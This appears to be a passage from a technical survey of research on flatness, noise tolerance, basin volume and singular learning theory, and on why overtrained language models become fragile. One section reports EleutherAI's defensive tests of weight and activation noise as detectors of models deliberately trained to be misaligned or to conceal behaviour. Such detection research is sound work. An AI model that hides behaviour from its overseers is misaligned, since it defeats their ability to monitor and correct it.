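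No perfect fit is flatter than this useless network. With squared error, the trace at a perfect fit is twice the average of ‖∇f‖² over the training examples, where ∇f lists the slopes of the output with respect to the weights. If only one neuron is active, with activation h and outgoing weight v, then

‖∇f‖² = 31v² + h²

The 31 comes from the 30 inputs and the bias. The output hv must be 1 or −1, so this sum is at least 2√31 (about 11.1), and the trace is at least 22.3. Wen and colleagues prove that using more neurons at once can't lower this bound.

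The task also has a good solution with four neurons, one for each combination of signs in ±x₁ ± x₂ − 1. Exactly one of them is active for any input, so a suitably scaled version of this network also has a trace of 22.3. It gets all billion inputs right, but noise tolerance does not distinguish it from the network that only memorises.

Without a bias, a neuron that responds to any input at all responds to at least a quarter of possible inputs, so it can't single out one example. Low sharpness then limits the size of the weights. Wen and colleagues prove that among networks without biases, the test error of the flattest ones that fit the training data shrinks roughly in proportion to the input dimension divided by the number of training examples.

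In the network with biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but it generalised much worse, and its test performance began to decline after 4,000 passes. Weight decay may have given the network trained with gradient descent an advantage, so this comparison alone doesn't show that flatness was harmful.

In the last row of the table, memorising networks are again among the flattest, yet SAM found a solution that generalised almost perfectly. This held even when Wen and colleagues limited the size of the first layer, which kept SAM from reducing sharpness just by enlarging the weights. Low sharpness can't explain this success, because a network that only memorises could have been equally flat. Something else about how SAM moves through weight space must have favoured the solution that generalised.

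Training for flatness can therefore guarantee generalisation in one architecture and fail in another that differs only in its biases, depending on whether the architecture also has flat solutions that memorise the training data. These results come from tiny networks on an artificial task, and the memorising solution needs a neuron for every example, so it is unclear how often the problem arises in practice.

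### Training networks to be sharp

The opposite experiment is to prevent a network from becoming flat. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, started from grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and begins to generalise only much later. They trained a small transformer on half of the possible sums in modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. They measured relative flatness, which combines a layer's curvature with the size of its weights and is lower for flatter networks. It stayed high while the network memorised the sums, then fell sharply at about the time the network began to get unseen sums right. This timing is consistent with flatness causing generalisation, but flatness could also be a side effect of whatever made the network generalise.

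Han and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that rewarded sharpness, and removed the term after 200 passes through the training data. While the term was active, training accuracy was close to 100%, but validation accuracy stayed around 60%, compared with 78% for ordinary training. After they removed it, validation accuracy rose to about 78%, and the measured sharpness fell from 2,210 to 1.9. A vision transformer trained on 100 ImageNet classes reached about 38% accuracy with the term active throughout training and 43% without it. Two small language models showed a similar pattern on a sentiment task. Han and colleagues conclude that relative flatness may be necessary for generalisation.

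When Han and colleagues removed the reward at pass 200, they also raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, let it decline gradually, introduced weight decay and stopped normalising the features. Any of these other changes could have contributed to the recovery. They checked that normalising the features and limiting the weights had no effect on ordinary training, but did not test the new learning rate and weight decay with the reward still in place.

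The reward itself also did more than make the network sharp. To save computing time, Han and colleagues used an upper bound on relative flatness:

‖W‖² · ‖φ‖² · (1 − Σp²)

Here W is the last layer's weight matrix, φ is the list of features it receives, and p holds the predicted class probabilities. The final factor is largest when the network gives every class the same probability. With φ normalised to length 1 and the length of W limited to 50, the expression can't exceed 2,500 × 0.9 = 2,250 for ten classes. A value of 2,210 therefore means the network gave all classes almost equal probabilities, at least in the softened form that the reward uses.

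With a weight of 0.01, the reward lowered the loss by about 22. A network that guesses has an ordinary loss of only 2.3, so keeping the predictions uncertain lowered the loss far more than raising the probability of the right answer. This could have harmed generalisation whether or not sharpness affects it.

In another experiment, they penalised the clustering of features by class. At the strength they chose, accuracy hardly changed, so they conclude that clustering isn't necessary for generalisation. At ten times that strength, training accuracy still approached 100% by the end, but validation accuracy stayed below 60%, much as with the sharpness reward. Training was unstable at this setting, but the result is a reason for caution because it shows that strong interference with an apparently unnecessary property can also prevent a network from generalising.

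Even a clean version of the experiment would show only that one way of making networks sharp harms them. Flatness is necessary for generalisation only if every network that generalises is flat. That is hard to reconcile with the augmented networks of Mason-Williams and colleagues, which were much sharper than ordinary networks by the same measure but also more accurate. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that encouraging flatter minima doesn't substantially improve generalisation, and suggest that relative flatness may be more useful for diagnosis than as a training target.

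### A penalty that depends on how the weights are written

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, identifies another problem with the upper bound. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its output scores, so adding the same list of numbers to the weights of every class leaves all predictions unchanged. With one feature and two classes, the weights 1 and −1 give the same probabilities as 11 and 9, but ‖W‖² rises from 2 to 202. Exact relative flatness stays the same, while the upper bound becomes 101 times as large.

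This matters for training because the gradient of the bound changes too. Opazo made 45 pairs of networks with identical predictions but bounds that differed by a factor of 100, and trained both networks in each pair for one step with the same sharpness reward. Afterwards, the predictions differed in every pair. In five pairs of complete ResNets, the largest difference in a predicted probability was at least 0.99. The problem disappeared when Opazo first removed the shared part by subtracting the average of the class weights from each class's weights.

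The factor of 100 was deliberate. In ordinary ResNets, the shared part made the bound only 10% to 12% too large at first, and weight decay then reduced the excess, so the symmetry alone is unlikely to explain the results of Han and colleagues. However, the reward also makes the shared part grow, because this increases the bound without changing any prediction. In five CIFAR-10 runs with no limit on the shared part, it had started to grow out of control by the fourth pass.

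Opazo also repeated the longer experiments. In five CIFAR-10 runs, the reward lowered accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and accuracy rose by 11.9 points after Opazo removed the reward and changed the optimiser settings. The harm and recovery are therefore real, but the resemblance to grokking is weaker. Three of the networks memorised their training images but didn't show the ten-point gap in test accuracy that Opazo had set as the criterion, and the other two showed the gap but hadn't memorised the images. In those two, the reward interfered with learning the training data as well as with generalising from it.

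The results for modular addition were also inconclusive. The criterion required networks to generalise at least 3,000 steps late, but none of the rewarded networks that generalised met it, and three hadn't generalised when training stopped at 100,000 steps. In a separate test with five pairs of networks, Opazo changed only the shared part, which kept the bound about 100 times as high in one network as in the other. Both networks in each pair began to generalise at the same step, so the value of the bound alone can't determine when grokking happens. Versions of the reward without the symmetry problem met the full criterion on CIFAR-10 in only one or two runs out of five. Opazo therefore considers it unresolved whether relative flatness itself is necessary.

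### Networks for noisy hardware

Some experimental low-power chips store weights as electrical conductances, which are never quite exact. Networks on these chips have to tolerate noise in their weights, so this tolerance is useful even if it doesn't improve ordinary test accuracy. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues study how to train for it in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*. They scale the noise to the largest weight in each filter (a small group of weights within a layer), so that rescaling the weights can't reduce the noise's effect.

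It seems natural to train with the same amount of noise as the chip will have, but they derive a PAC-Bayes bound that can favour more:

1. More weight noise generally means a higher average test loss. The test loss under the chip's noise σ_test is therefore below the test loss under some larger noise σ_train.
2. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the test loss under σ_train by the training loss under the same noise, plus a penalty that grows with ‖w‖²/σ_train².
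3. Raising σ_train increases the noisy training loss but reduces the penalty. If the penalty falls by more than the loss rises, training with more noise than the chip has gives the better guarantee.

A network with a better guarantee does not necessarily perform better, so the idea was tested with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The table shows test accuracy for different amounts of noise in the trained network.

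| Training method | No noise | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3% | 77.2% | 72.0% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.05 | 78.7% | 77.7% | 76.3% | 70.4% | 56.6% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.08 | 77.1% | 76.2% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 61.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 81.2% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 64.4% | 53.6% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 80.3% | 79.1% | 76.8% | 66.5% | 52.9% |
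| SAM, ρ = 0.8 | 72.3% | 71.0% | 67.0% | 50.9% | 19.0% |

Among the networks trained with random noise, the best one at each test noise level had been trained with more noise than it was tested with. Its advantage over the network trained at the test noise level was negligible at σ = 0.02 and about two percentage points at σ = 0.07.

The first column bears directly on generalisation. Random noise during training made the networks much more tolerant of noise, but without noise in the finished network they were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones. If average-case noise tolerance by itself improved generalisation, accuracy should have risen too. Accuracy did rise in the replay experiments described above, which used no data augmentation. Jacobson and colleagues used augmentation, weight decay and softened labels, so random noise may help mainly when training includes little else to prevent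 overfitting.

SAM improved accuracy without noise and with small amounts of it, but training with random noise worked better when the noise was large. Simulations of two real memory technologies showed the same pattern. SAM was best on the more precise one. On the less precise one, accuracy was 65.6% with ordinary training, 68.4% with the best version of SAM and 74.0% with random noise training.

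SAM's weakness at large noise seems to come from a vanishing gradient. A large ascent step quickly drives the weights into a flat region where the loss is still high, and training stalls because the gradients there are small. A network can therefore end up in a flat region because it has failed to learn. This may also be why a large radius lowered accuracy in Deng and Pang's experiments.

Jacobson and colleagues reduced the problem by increasing the perturbation from zero during training. At σ = 0.07, this raised the best accuracy from 53.6% to 60.2% for SAM and from 61.4% to 65.3% for random noise.

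They also tracked sharpness, meaning how much random noise raised the loss, on training and test images. Late in training, training sharpness often fell while test sharpness rose. With noise of σ = 0.07, SAM and ordinary training had almost the same training sharpness throughout, but SAM's test sharpness was much lower in the earlier passes. Arpit had found that noise changes a network's outputs by nearly the same amount on training and test images, so training and test sharpness may differ because the loss also depends on whether the outputs are right.

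With both ordinary training and SAM, test accuracy under noise peaked before the end of training, even though ordinary training was still improving accuracy without noise. Jacobson and colleagues kept the version of each network from the pass with the highest test accuracy under noise. This makes their figures somewhat optimistic and probably favours SAM, since networks trained with large random noise had no such peak. Some of SAM's tolerance therefore comes from stopping at the right time, and the sharpness of the training loss would not have shown when to stop.

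## Noise tolerance as volume in parameter space

Ordinary training doesn't reward noise tolerance, so it isn't obvious why training should find tolerant weights. The learning rate is part of the explanation, because training with large steps can't settle in a narrow valley. The volume hypothesis offers another explanation, which depends much less on the training method. It holds that solutions that tolerate noise in every direction fill far more of weight space than fragile ones, so almost any search that reaches a low training loss should end at a tolerant solution.

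### How width turns into volume

The basin around a trained network is the region in which the training loss stays below some threshold. A basin twice as wide as another in one direction has twice the volume. If it is twice as wide in N directions, it has 2ᴺ times the volume, which is about 10³⁰ for N = 100. With a million weights, a basin only 1% wider in every direction has more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ times the volume. A basin that tolerates slightly more noise than another can therefore be vastly easier to hit by chance.

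To explain generalisation, this account needs the two premises mentioned at the start: flat solutions generalise better, and training favours large volumes. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, make the premise about training precise. They compare two regions of weight space, A and B, with equally low training loss:

P(A) / P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B)

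P(A) is the probability that training ends in region A of parameter space. The volume of A is the probability that randomly drawn initial weights lie in A, and the density of A is P(A) divided by this volume. If A has a billion times the volume of another region B, training is more likely to end in A than in B unless B's density is at least a billion times A's.

In the strongest version of the hypothesis, the densities are equal, and training amounts to a random pick among low-loss weights. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. Gradient descent moves fastest along steep directions, so the weights don't spread out within a basin as random picks would. They find a weaker version reasonable, in which the chance of ending in a basin is proportional to its total volume.

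*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) defines the hypothesis by the total volume of weights with zero training error and low test error. Scherlis and Belrose measure individual basins instead, as do Fan and colleagues. The sizes of individual basins are weak evidence about the total volume unless one also knows how many basins there are, because a million small basins can together have more volume than one large one.

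### Measuring a basin

The usual way to estimate the volume of a basin has four steps:

1. Draw a random direction u in weight space.
2. Move away from the trained weights along u until the loss reaches the threshold, and record the distance r(u).
3. Repeat for many directions and average r(u)ⁿ, where n is the number of weights.
4. Multiply the average by the volume of an n-dimensional ball with radius 1.

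*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* applies this method with 3,000 directions to networks that read house numbers. They were trained like the pair described at the start, with varying rewards for wrong answers on a separate set of images. Networks with lower test accuracy had smaller basins. The basins around good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those around bad ones. In a network with 270,000 weights, a basin only about 9% wider in every direction has 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume.

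On a small task with two intertwined spirals, the same search for wrong answers started from points along the path of ordinary training and found bad solutions close to every one. The volume hypothesis explains why training still misses them. But ordinary training never rewards wrong answers, so this comparison can't show whether volume ranks the networks that people train in practice.

Fan and colleagues point out flaws in the estimator. It measures only the parts of the basin that a straight line from the trained weights can reach without leaving the basin. It also raises the distances to the power n, the number of weights, so the longest one dominates the average. With a million weights, a direction 1% longer than the rest contributes over 10^4000 times as much as each of the others. A small basin can therefore look large because one random direction happened to line up with a flat axis.

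More often, the estimate is far too low. Suppose a basin in 1,000 dimensions is an ellipsoid that extends 1 unit along half of its axes and 10 units along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball with radius √10, or about 3.2. But a random direction mixes short and long axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the basin's edge to about 1.4. An estimate from one such direction is too low by about 350 orders of magnitude. Taking the largest of 3,000 estimates would typically reduce the error by only about 30 orders of magnitude.

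The third flaw is that rescaling can change the estimate, though it affects volume less than curvature. Fan and colleagues show that the estimate for the two-weight network is the same at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), because rescaling stretches the basin in one direction and squeezes it equally in the other. The two effects cancel only if the layers have the same number of weights. Doubling every weight in a layer of 1,000 and halving every weight in the next layer of 10 multiplies the volume by 2⁹⁹⁰. In their experiments, Fan and colleagues scale the perturbations to the size of the weights in each layer or filter, which largely removes this problem.

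### Better sampling

Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling long directions more often. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P that enlarges its components in flat directions and shrinks those in steep ones, which gives v = Pu. They then average (r/‖v‖)ⁿ, where r is the distance to the edge along v. Dividing by ‖v‖ corrects for the uneven sampling. In the ellipsoid example, every sample gives the exact volume if P multiplies the components along the short axes by 0.32 and those along the long axes by 3.2.

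Computing the matrix P requires the curvature along each weight, which Scherlis and Belrose estimate for large networks from the running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already stores. Whether a choice of P helps is easy to tell, because the method almost never overestimates the volume by much. The chance of an estimate 100 orders of magnitude too high is at most 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, so a larger estimate is practically always a better one. Nobody knows how far even the improved estimates fall below the true volume.

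Ordinary volume is infinite when some weights have no effect, such as those attached to pixels that are blank in every image, so Scherlis and Belrose instead estimate the probability that random initial weights fall inside the region. They define the region by how little the network's outputs change, measured by KL divergence, so they don't need labels. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is 1 in 10^360,000,000. That corresponds to about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits needed to store a weight in standard precision. The estimate is therefore a loose measure of how much information the model contains.

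They compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, one of which was trained to do badly on a separate set of images. By the end of training, that network had the smaller volume, even when they measured volume on training images that both networks handled equally well. But its volume was larger for much of training and fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, when its loss on new images began to rise far above the other's. Volume generally shrank during training, including in Pythia, so a large volume can also mean that a network hasn't learned much yet.

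### Networks found by guessing

If volume explains generalisation, randomly guessed weights that happen to fit the training data should also do well on test data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* by drawing weights uniformly between −1 and 1 until a network classified every training image correctly. The network had over 10,000 weights and had to tell two classes apart. They used only 2 to 32 training images, because coin-flip labels would match all 32 only once in about four billion attempts. The guessed networks performed about as well on test images as networks trained by gradient descent.

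Chiang and colleagues compared networks with a similar training loss, after normalising the weights. They acknowledge that gradient descent would otherwise look much better, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another reason why guessed and trained networks had similar test accuracy. Weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large starting values for training. They produce large outputs, so once the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss and its gradient almost vanish and training stalls. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, trained networks averaged 83.6% on test images from this start, compared with 82.8% for guessed networks. With a standard initialisation, trained networks reached 96.3%. Guessed networks didn't improve, because the scale of the weights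 doesn't affect which label they choose.

The best solutions in this experiment therefore occupied only a small part of the volume that fits the data, but gradient descent still found them. It also improved almost every guessed network it started from, although those networks already fitted the training images. Widening the networks helped training but not guessing. These results count against the claim that guessed and trained networks generalise similarly, although Fan and colleagues cite the study in support of it.

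Networks with guessed weights still reached about 83% accuracy on a task where chance is 50%, so something other than gradient descent helped. *Neural Redshift* (2024) credits the architecture, because networks with random weights mostly compute simple functions. The results of Chiang and colleagues hold with a different loss function but not with an architecture that lacks this bias. If this explanation is right, volume is a sign of simplicity, and guessed networks generalise only when simple functions suit the task.

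In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis (2020) found that how often training arrives at a function correlates well with the function's estimated probability under random sampling of parameters. Peleg and Hein object that the estimate assumes infinitely wide networks.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explains why studies disagree. They restricted each weight to +1 or −1, which makes the number of possible networks finite. They then ran a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time, and steered it away from combinations of training and test accuracy it had already visited often. From how strongly they had to steer it, they estimated how many networks have each combination. The table shows test accuracy on handwritten digits for one design with about 76,000 weights.

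| Training images | Typical network that fits them all | Gradient descent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The advantage of gradient descent also shrank in most of the other comparisons, which covered three designs and two datasets, but it was still between 5 and 14 points with 600 images. Volume therefore seems to explain more of generalisation as the amount of data increases.

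Estimates for ordinary, continuous weights are more favourable to the hypothesis. Zhang (2022) found in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* that, on a small spiral task, networks with very high test accuracy occupy most of the volume with zero training error. Pakman and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues that used larger training sets. In many of its models, the typical low-loss network generalised at least as well as one from carefully tuned gradient descent, though in one case this was not true of sufficiently wide networks. The theoretical study *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* treats the hypothesis as an open question for wide and deep networks.

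### When more data make solutions sharper

Fan and colleagues compared good solutions with better ones, rather than with deliberately bad ones. They trained networks of the same design on different amounts of correctly labelled data, then measured all the basins on the same small training set. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so it is also a solution to the 60-image problem. The measurements used 500 random directions and a loss threshold of 0.1.

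On the 60-image loss surface, the networks trained on only those images had much larger basins than those trained on all 60,000, whether measured by the average, longest or shortest distance to the edge. Yet the networks trained on 60 images scored only 67.5% on test images, compared with 97.7% for the others. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on 50 images also had larger basins, but they scored 19.7%, compared with 52.8% for those trained on all the data.

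This supports only one of the two premises. Training on 60 images does end in a large basin, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but the flattest solutions were not the best. Much better solutions exist on the same loss surface, in basins so small that training on 60 images almost never finds them.

Adding data changes which basins are large. The basins of small-data networks shrink rapidly and soon disappear, because those networks get the new images wrong. Basins of large-data networks shrink as well, but they survive and become the largest ones left. For image classifiers, the longest distance to the edge of the basin that training found followed a power law:

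r_max ∝ D^α

Here D is the number of training images. For one fully connected MNIST network, α was about −0.18, so ten times as much data shortened the distance by about a third. The relation held over three orders of magnitude, but lowering the loss threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 changed α to −0.26.

Sharpness is not a good criterion for choosing solutions. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images instead of correctly labelled ones, the basins shrank even more, and generalisation suffered. Most sharp solutions are probably bad, with a few excellent ones among them, and one can't tell which are which from volume alone.

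With the training set fixed, larger basins were again associated with higher test accuracy when batch size varied, and SAM produced larger basins and slightly better accuracy. Among networks that differed only in their random seed, the relation was noisy and depended on the task and the amount of data. Noise tolerance can therefore help to choose between training methods on one dataset, but using it to decide whether to collect more data would lead to the wrong choice. Mason-Williams and colleagues found a similar reversal with data augmentation.

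The prediction about training also had exceptions. On the spiral task and in modular addition, networks trained on fairly large datasets did not end in the largest known basins. Fan and colleagues suggest that these smaller basins may be numerous enough to have a large total volume. This is possible, and the differences in basin size were no larger than those between random seeds, but they didn't count the basins. Measuring single basins can't refute the hypothesis if a large basin counts as support and a small one is taken only to imply that there are many like it.

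### Grokking from flat to sharp

Fan and colleagues also followed networks through grokking. They trained a small network on about a third of all sums modulo 97. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose sharply. The basin shrank steadily over the same period, starting before test accuracy began to rise.

Han and colleagues had seen the opposite in a small transformer, which became flatter as it began to generalise. They concluded that relative flatness may be necessary for generalisation. The studies used different networks and measures. Relative flatness covers only one layer, and it can improve simply because the network becomes more confident. Basin volume depends on how far all the weights can move before the loss crosses a threshold. A network could therefore become flatter by one measure and sharper by the other.

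The volume result rules out the broad claim that networks must move to wider basins to generalise, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim about relative flatness. Fan and colleagues suggest that the final networks are simple in another sense, because they use the cyclic structure of the problem. A network whose weights follow a regular pattern can have a short description even if each weight must be precise. Noise tolerance can also shorten a description, but here a pattern in the weights may have mattered more.

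### How fast the volume shrinks

If the loss is quadratic, the volume of a basin is proportional to 1/√det(H), where det(H) is the product of all the curvatures. The volume is infinite if any direction has no curvature. The logarithm of det(H) is a common measure of flatness, but *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes that it is ill-defined for neural networks. Their minima are usually degenerate, meaning the loss has no curvature in some directions.

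Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models of this kind, looks at how fast the volume shrinks as the permitted rise in loss, ε, approaches zero. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) gives the relation for the region near a minimum as

V(ε) ≈ ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

up to a constant factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The logarithm drops out when m = 1, as in the following example.

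The loss L = w² stays below ε when w is within ε^(1/2) of zero, so its basin has width 2ε^(1/2) and the exponent λ is ½. For L = w⁴, the loss stays below ε when w is within ε^(1/4) of zero, so the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is ¼.

| Permitted rise ε | Width for L = w² | Width for L = w⁴ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 3.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 100 |

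As the loss threshold falls, the ratio of the degenerate basin's volume to the quadratic basin's volume grows. With many weights, these ratios multiply. A low λ therefore means that a relatively large volume of parameter space has very low loss, and according to *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the theory predicts that networks are biased towards points with low λ.

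The Hessian captures part of this. If the loss is quadratic in some directions and exactly constant in all others, λ is half the number of curved directions. For the networks A and B, with 50 weights each, λ is 1 for A and 25 for B, which agrees with their description lengths but not with worst-case sharpness. Higher powers also add to λ but don't appear in the Hessian. For example, L = w² + v⁴ has one curved direction, but its λ is ½ + ¼ = ¾. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) proves a more general inequality between λ and the number of curved directions.

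The coefficient λ also avoids the rescaling problem. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites a proof that no smooth, reversible change of parameters alters λ. Such a change can stretch a basin, which affects the constant in front of ε^λ but not the exponent. In the two-weight network, λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

For the same reason, λ doesn't measure noise tolerance. The losses w² and 100w² have the same λ, but the same noise increases the second a hundred times as much. Scherlis and Belrose prefer to estimate the volume itself at a practical threshold, partly because they want to compare unrelated networks. As they varied the threshold, Pythia's volume shrank roughly as it would for a purely quadratic loss, without the degeneracy that other researchers find. They suspect this is because they measured changes in outputs instead of training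 loss, or because they used the initialisation distribution instead of ordinary volume.

Estimating λ involves a kind of weight noise. One draws nearby weights with probability proportional to e^(−t × rise in loss), where t is large, and multiplies the average rise by t. For L = w² the average rise is 1/(2t), and for L = w⁴ it is 1/(4t), which gives the correct λ values of ½ and ¼. This noise spreads furthest in the directions where the loss is flattest, whereas the basic experiment uses equal noise in every direction. *The Local Learning Coefficient* compares the estimator to PAC-Bayes measures of flatness with a particular choice of noise.

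The essay *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it* criticises singular learning theory, but still calls it a valuable correction to the older view that Hessian eigenvalues fully control learning.

### Local volume as a detector of unusual behaviour

Scherlis and Belrose hoped that measuring local volume might eventually reveal hidden behaviour in models, because a model that deliberately conceals something might depend on more precisely tuned weights. EleutherAI, the research group where they developed the method, later tested this idea in two ways.

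One test compared normal language models with ones that other researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Adding random noise to the activations, the signals passing between layers, changed the misaligned models' behaviour more, which made them easy to identify. Adding random noise to the weights changed their behaviour slightly less than it changed the normal models' behaviour, the opposite of what EleutherAI expected. The two results still disagreed when the weight noise was restricted to the same layer as the activation noise.

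The other test used a local volume, measured for each input, to detect inputs on which a model behaves abnormally. The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random abnormal input above a random normal one. Treating inputs with a small volume as abnormal scored 0.38, below the 0.5 expected from chance. A version that compared the distances along a fixed set of directions scored 0.57, and the best method based on activations scored 0.76.

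Neither test concerned test error, so they don't settle whether volume is related to generalisation. But EleutherAI had also obtained negative results when using local volume to study which solutions training tends to find, and decided not to continue this research. It now studies how a model's behaviour changes with its training data, because data are much easier to interpret than weights.

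## Noise tolerance in language models

A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss is the cross-entropy of those predictions. Many studies instead report perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss, so a loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20. The model learns most of what it can do in pre-training, a long first stage of training on a huge collection of text.

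An image classifier may train on the same 50,000 pictures 200 times, but most pre-training of language models uses each text about once. Each batch is therefore new to the model when its loss is computed, so training loss and test loss are nearly equal. This leaves hardly any generalisation gap for noise tolerance to predict. Models still differ in test loss, so researchers can test whether those with a lower test loss tolerate more noise.

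Noise tolerance also matters in practice because developers usually change a model's weights after pre-training. They fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, or round its weights to fewer bits to save memory. If the weights are fragile, such changes can destroy some of what the model learned.

### Longer training makes small models more fragile

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained models with 15, 30 and 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text. These runs are very long for such small models. The 30-million-weight model's longest run used over 4,000 tokens per weight, whereas a well-known rule of thumb is about 20.

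They then ran the basic experiment on the finished models, adding Gaussian noise to the weights and measuring perplexity on unseen web text before and after. They scaled the noise in each layer to the typical size of that layer's weights at initialisation, so the amount of noise didn't depend on how long a model had trained.

Without noise, perplexity fell steadily as the number of training tokens grew, but the damage from a fixed amount of noise also rose steadily. Measuring the damage in perplexity does not explain this rise, since a given increase in loss raises perplexity less when the model's initial perplexity is lower. Up to a certain number of tokens, the improvement from training outweighed the extra damage. Beyond that, longer training made the models worse under noise, so their perplexity followed a U-shaped curve. With more noise, the curve turned upwards at a smaller number of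 tokens.

Springer and colleagues show how this can happen in a network that multiplies two d × d weight matrices to reproduce a linear map. Starting from small weights, training learns the features of the map one at a time, beginning with the strongest:

1. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s².
2. To represent the feature, each matrix needs a component of size √s, and this component amplifies any noise in the other matrix.
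3. If every weight has noise with standard deviation γ, the new feature therefore adds 2dγ²s to the average damage.
4. Learning the feature lowers the noisy loss only if s is greater than 2dγ².

With d = 10 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 0.2. Suppose the map has features of strength 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the rest are negligible.

| Features learned | Loss without noise | Damage from noise | Loss with noise |
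|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Learning the third feature helps only if the weights are not perturbed afterwards. At every stage, the better network tolerates less noise. Fan and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers, where training on more data led to smaller valleys in the loss landscape.

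Curvature explains only part of the damage that noise does to the language models. For models trained on 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens, the Hessian correctly predicted the effect of very small noise, but larger noise raised the loss far more than predicted.

### From random noise to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights in particular directions, so it might do more or less harm than random noise. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on tasks such as mathematics, code and sentiment classification. With a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning moved the weights about equally far regardless of the length of pre-training, but it did more damage to models that had been pre-trained for longer. A lower learning rate reduces the damage but may also keep the model from learning the new task well. Even with the best learning rate for each new task, perplexity on the original web text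 eventually rose with longer pre-training for four of six tasks.

The same effect appeared in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights whose developers published intermediate versions. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion version did up to 3% worse than the other on a test of instruction following and about 2% worse on science questions. It performed about as well as a version trained on half as many tokens.

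The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Large models may still be susceptible, because 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per weight for OLMo-7B, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B. Springer and colleagues leave open whether the effect would appear with longer training.

Another weakness of the OLMo-1B comparison, which they acknowledge, is that all the versions come from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later version had trained both for longer and at a lower learning rate.

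### The falling learning rate

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that the learning rate is the main cause. Since the stability limit on curvature is 2/η, lowering the learning rate η allows training to enter sharper regions. Nobody has proved that this limit governs language models, which train on small batches with more complicated optimisers, but if it does, noise tolerance should fall when the learning rate falls.

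One study added Gaussian noise to the weights of intermediate checkpoints from five open models and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. Two of the models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), were trained at a constant learning rate for most of training, with a rapid cut at the end. Their sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply when it fell. SmolLM3 checkpoints from after the cut began also lost much more of their general abilities when fine-tuned than earlier ones did.

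If the number of training tokens alone made models fragile, sensitivity should have risen throughout the phase when the learning rate was constant. The timing is therefore strong evidence that the learning rate is responsible, but Rofin and colleagues say they can't claim causality. Developers sometimes also change the training data when they cut the learning rate. In OLMo 2, for example, the final cut coincided with a switch to higher-quality text.

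*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* reports that in models with 93 and 170 million weights, the largest Hessian eigenvalues rose steeply after the first update and then fell sharply. Over the same period, the valley around the weights widened, as measured by the loss along a random direction. Large steps would be unstable while the landscape is still sharp, which is why training usually starts with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually.

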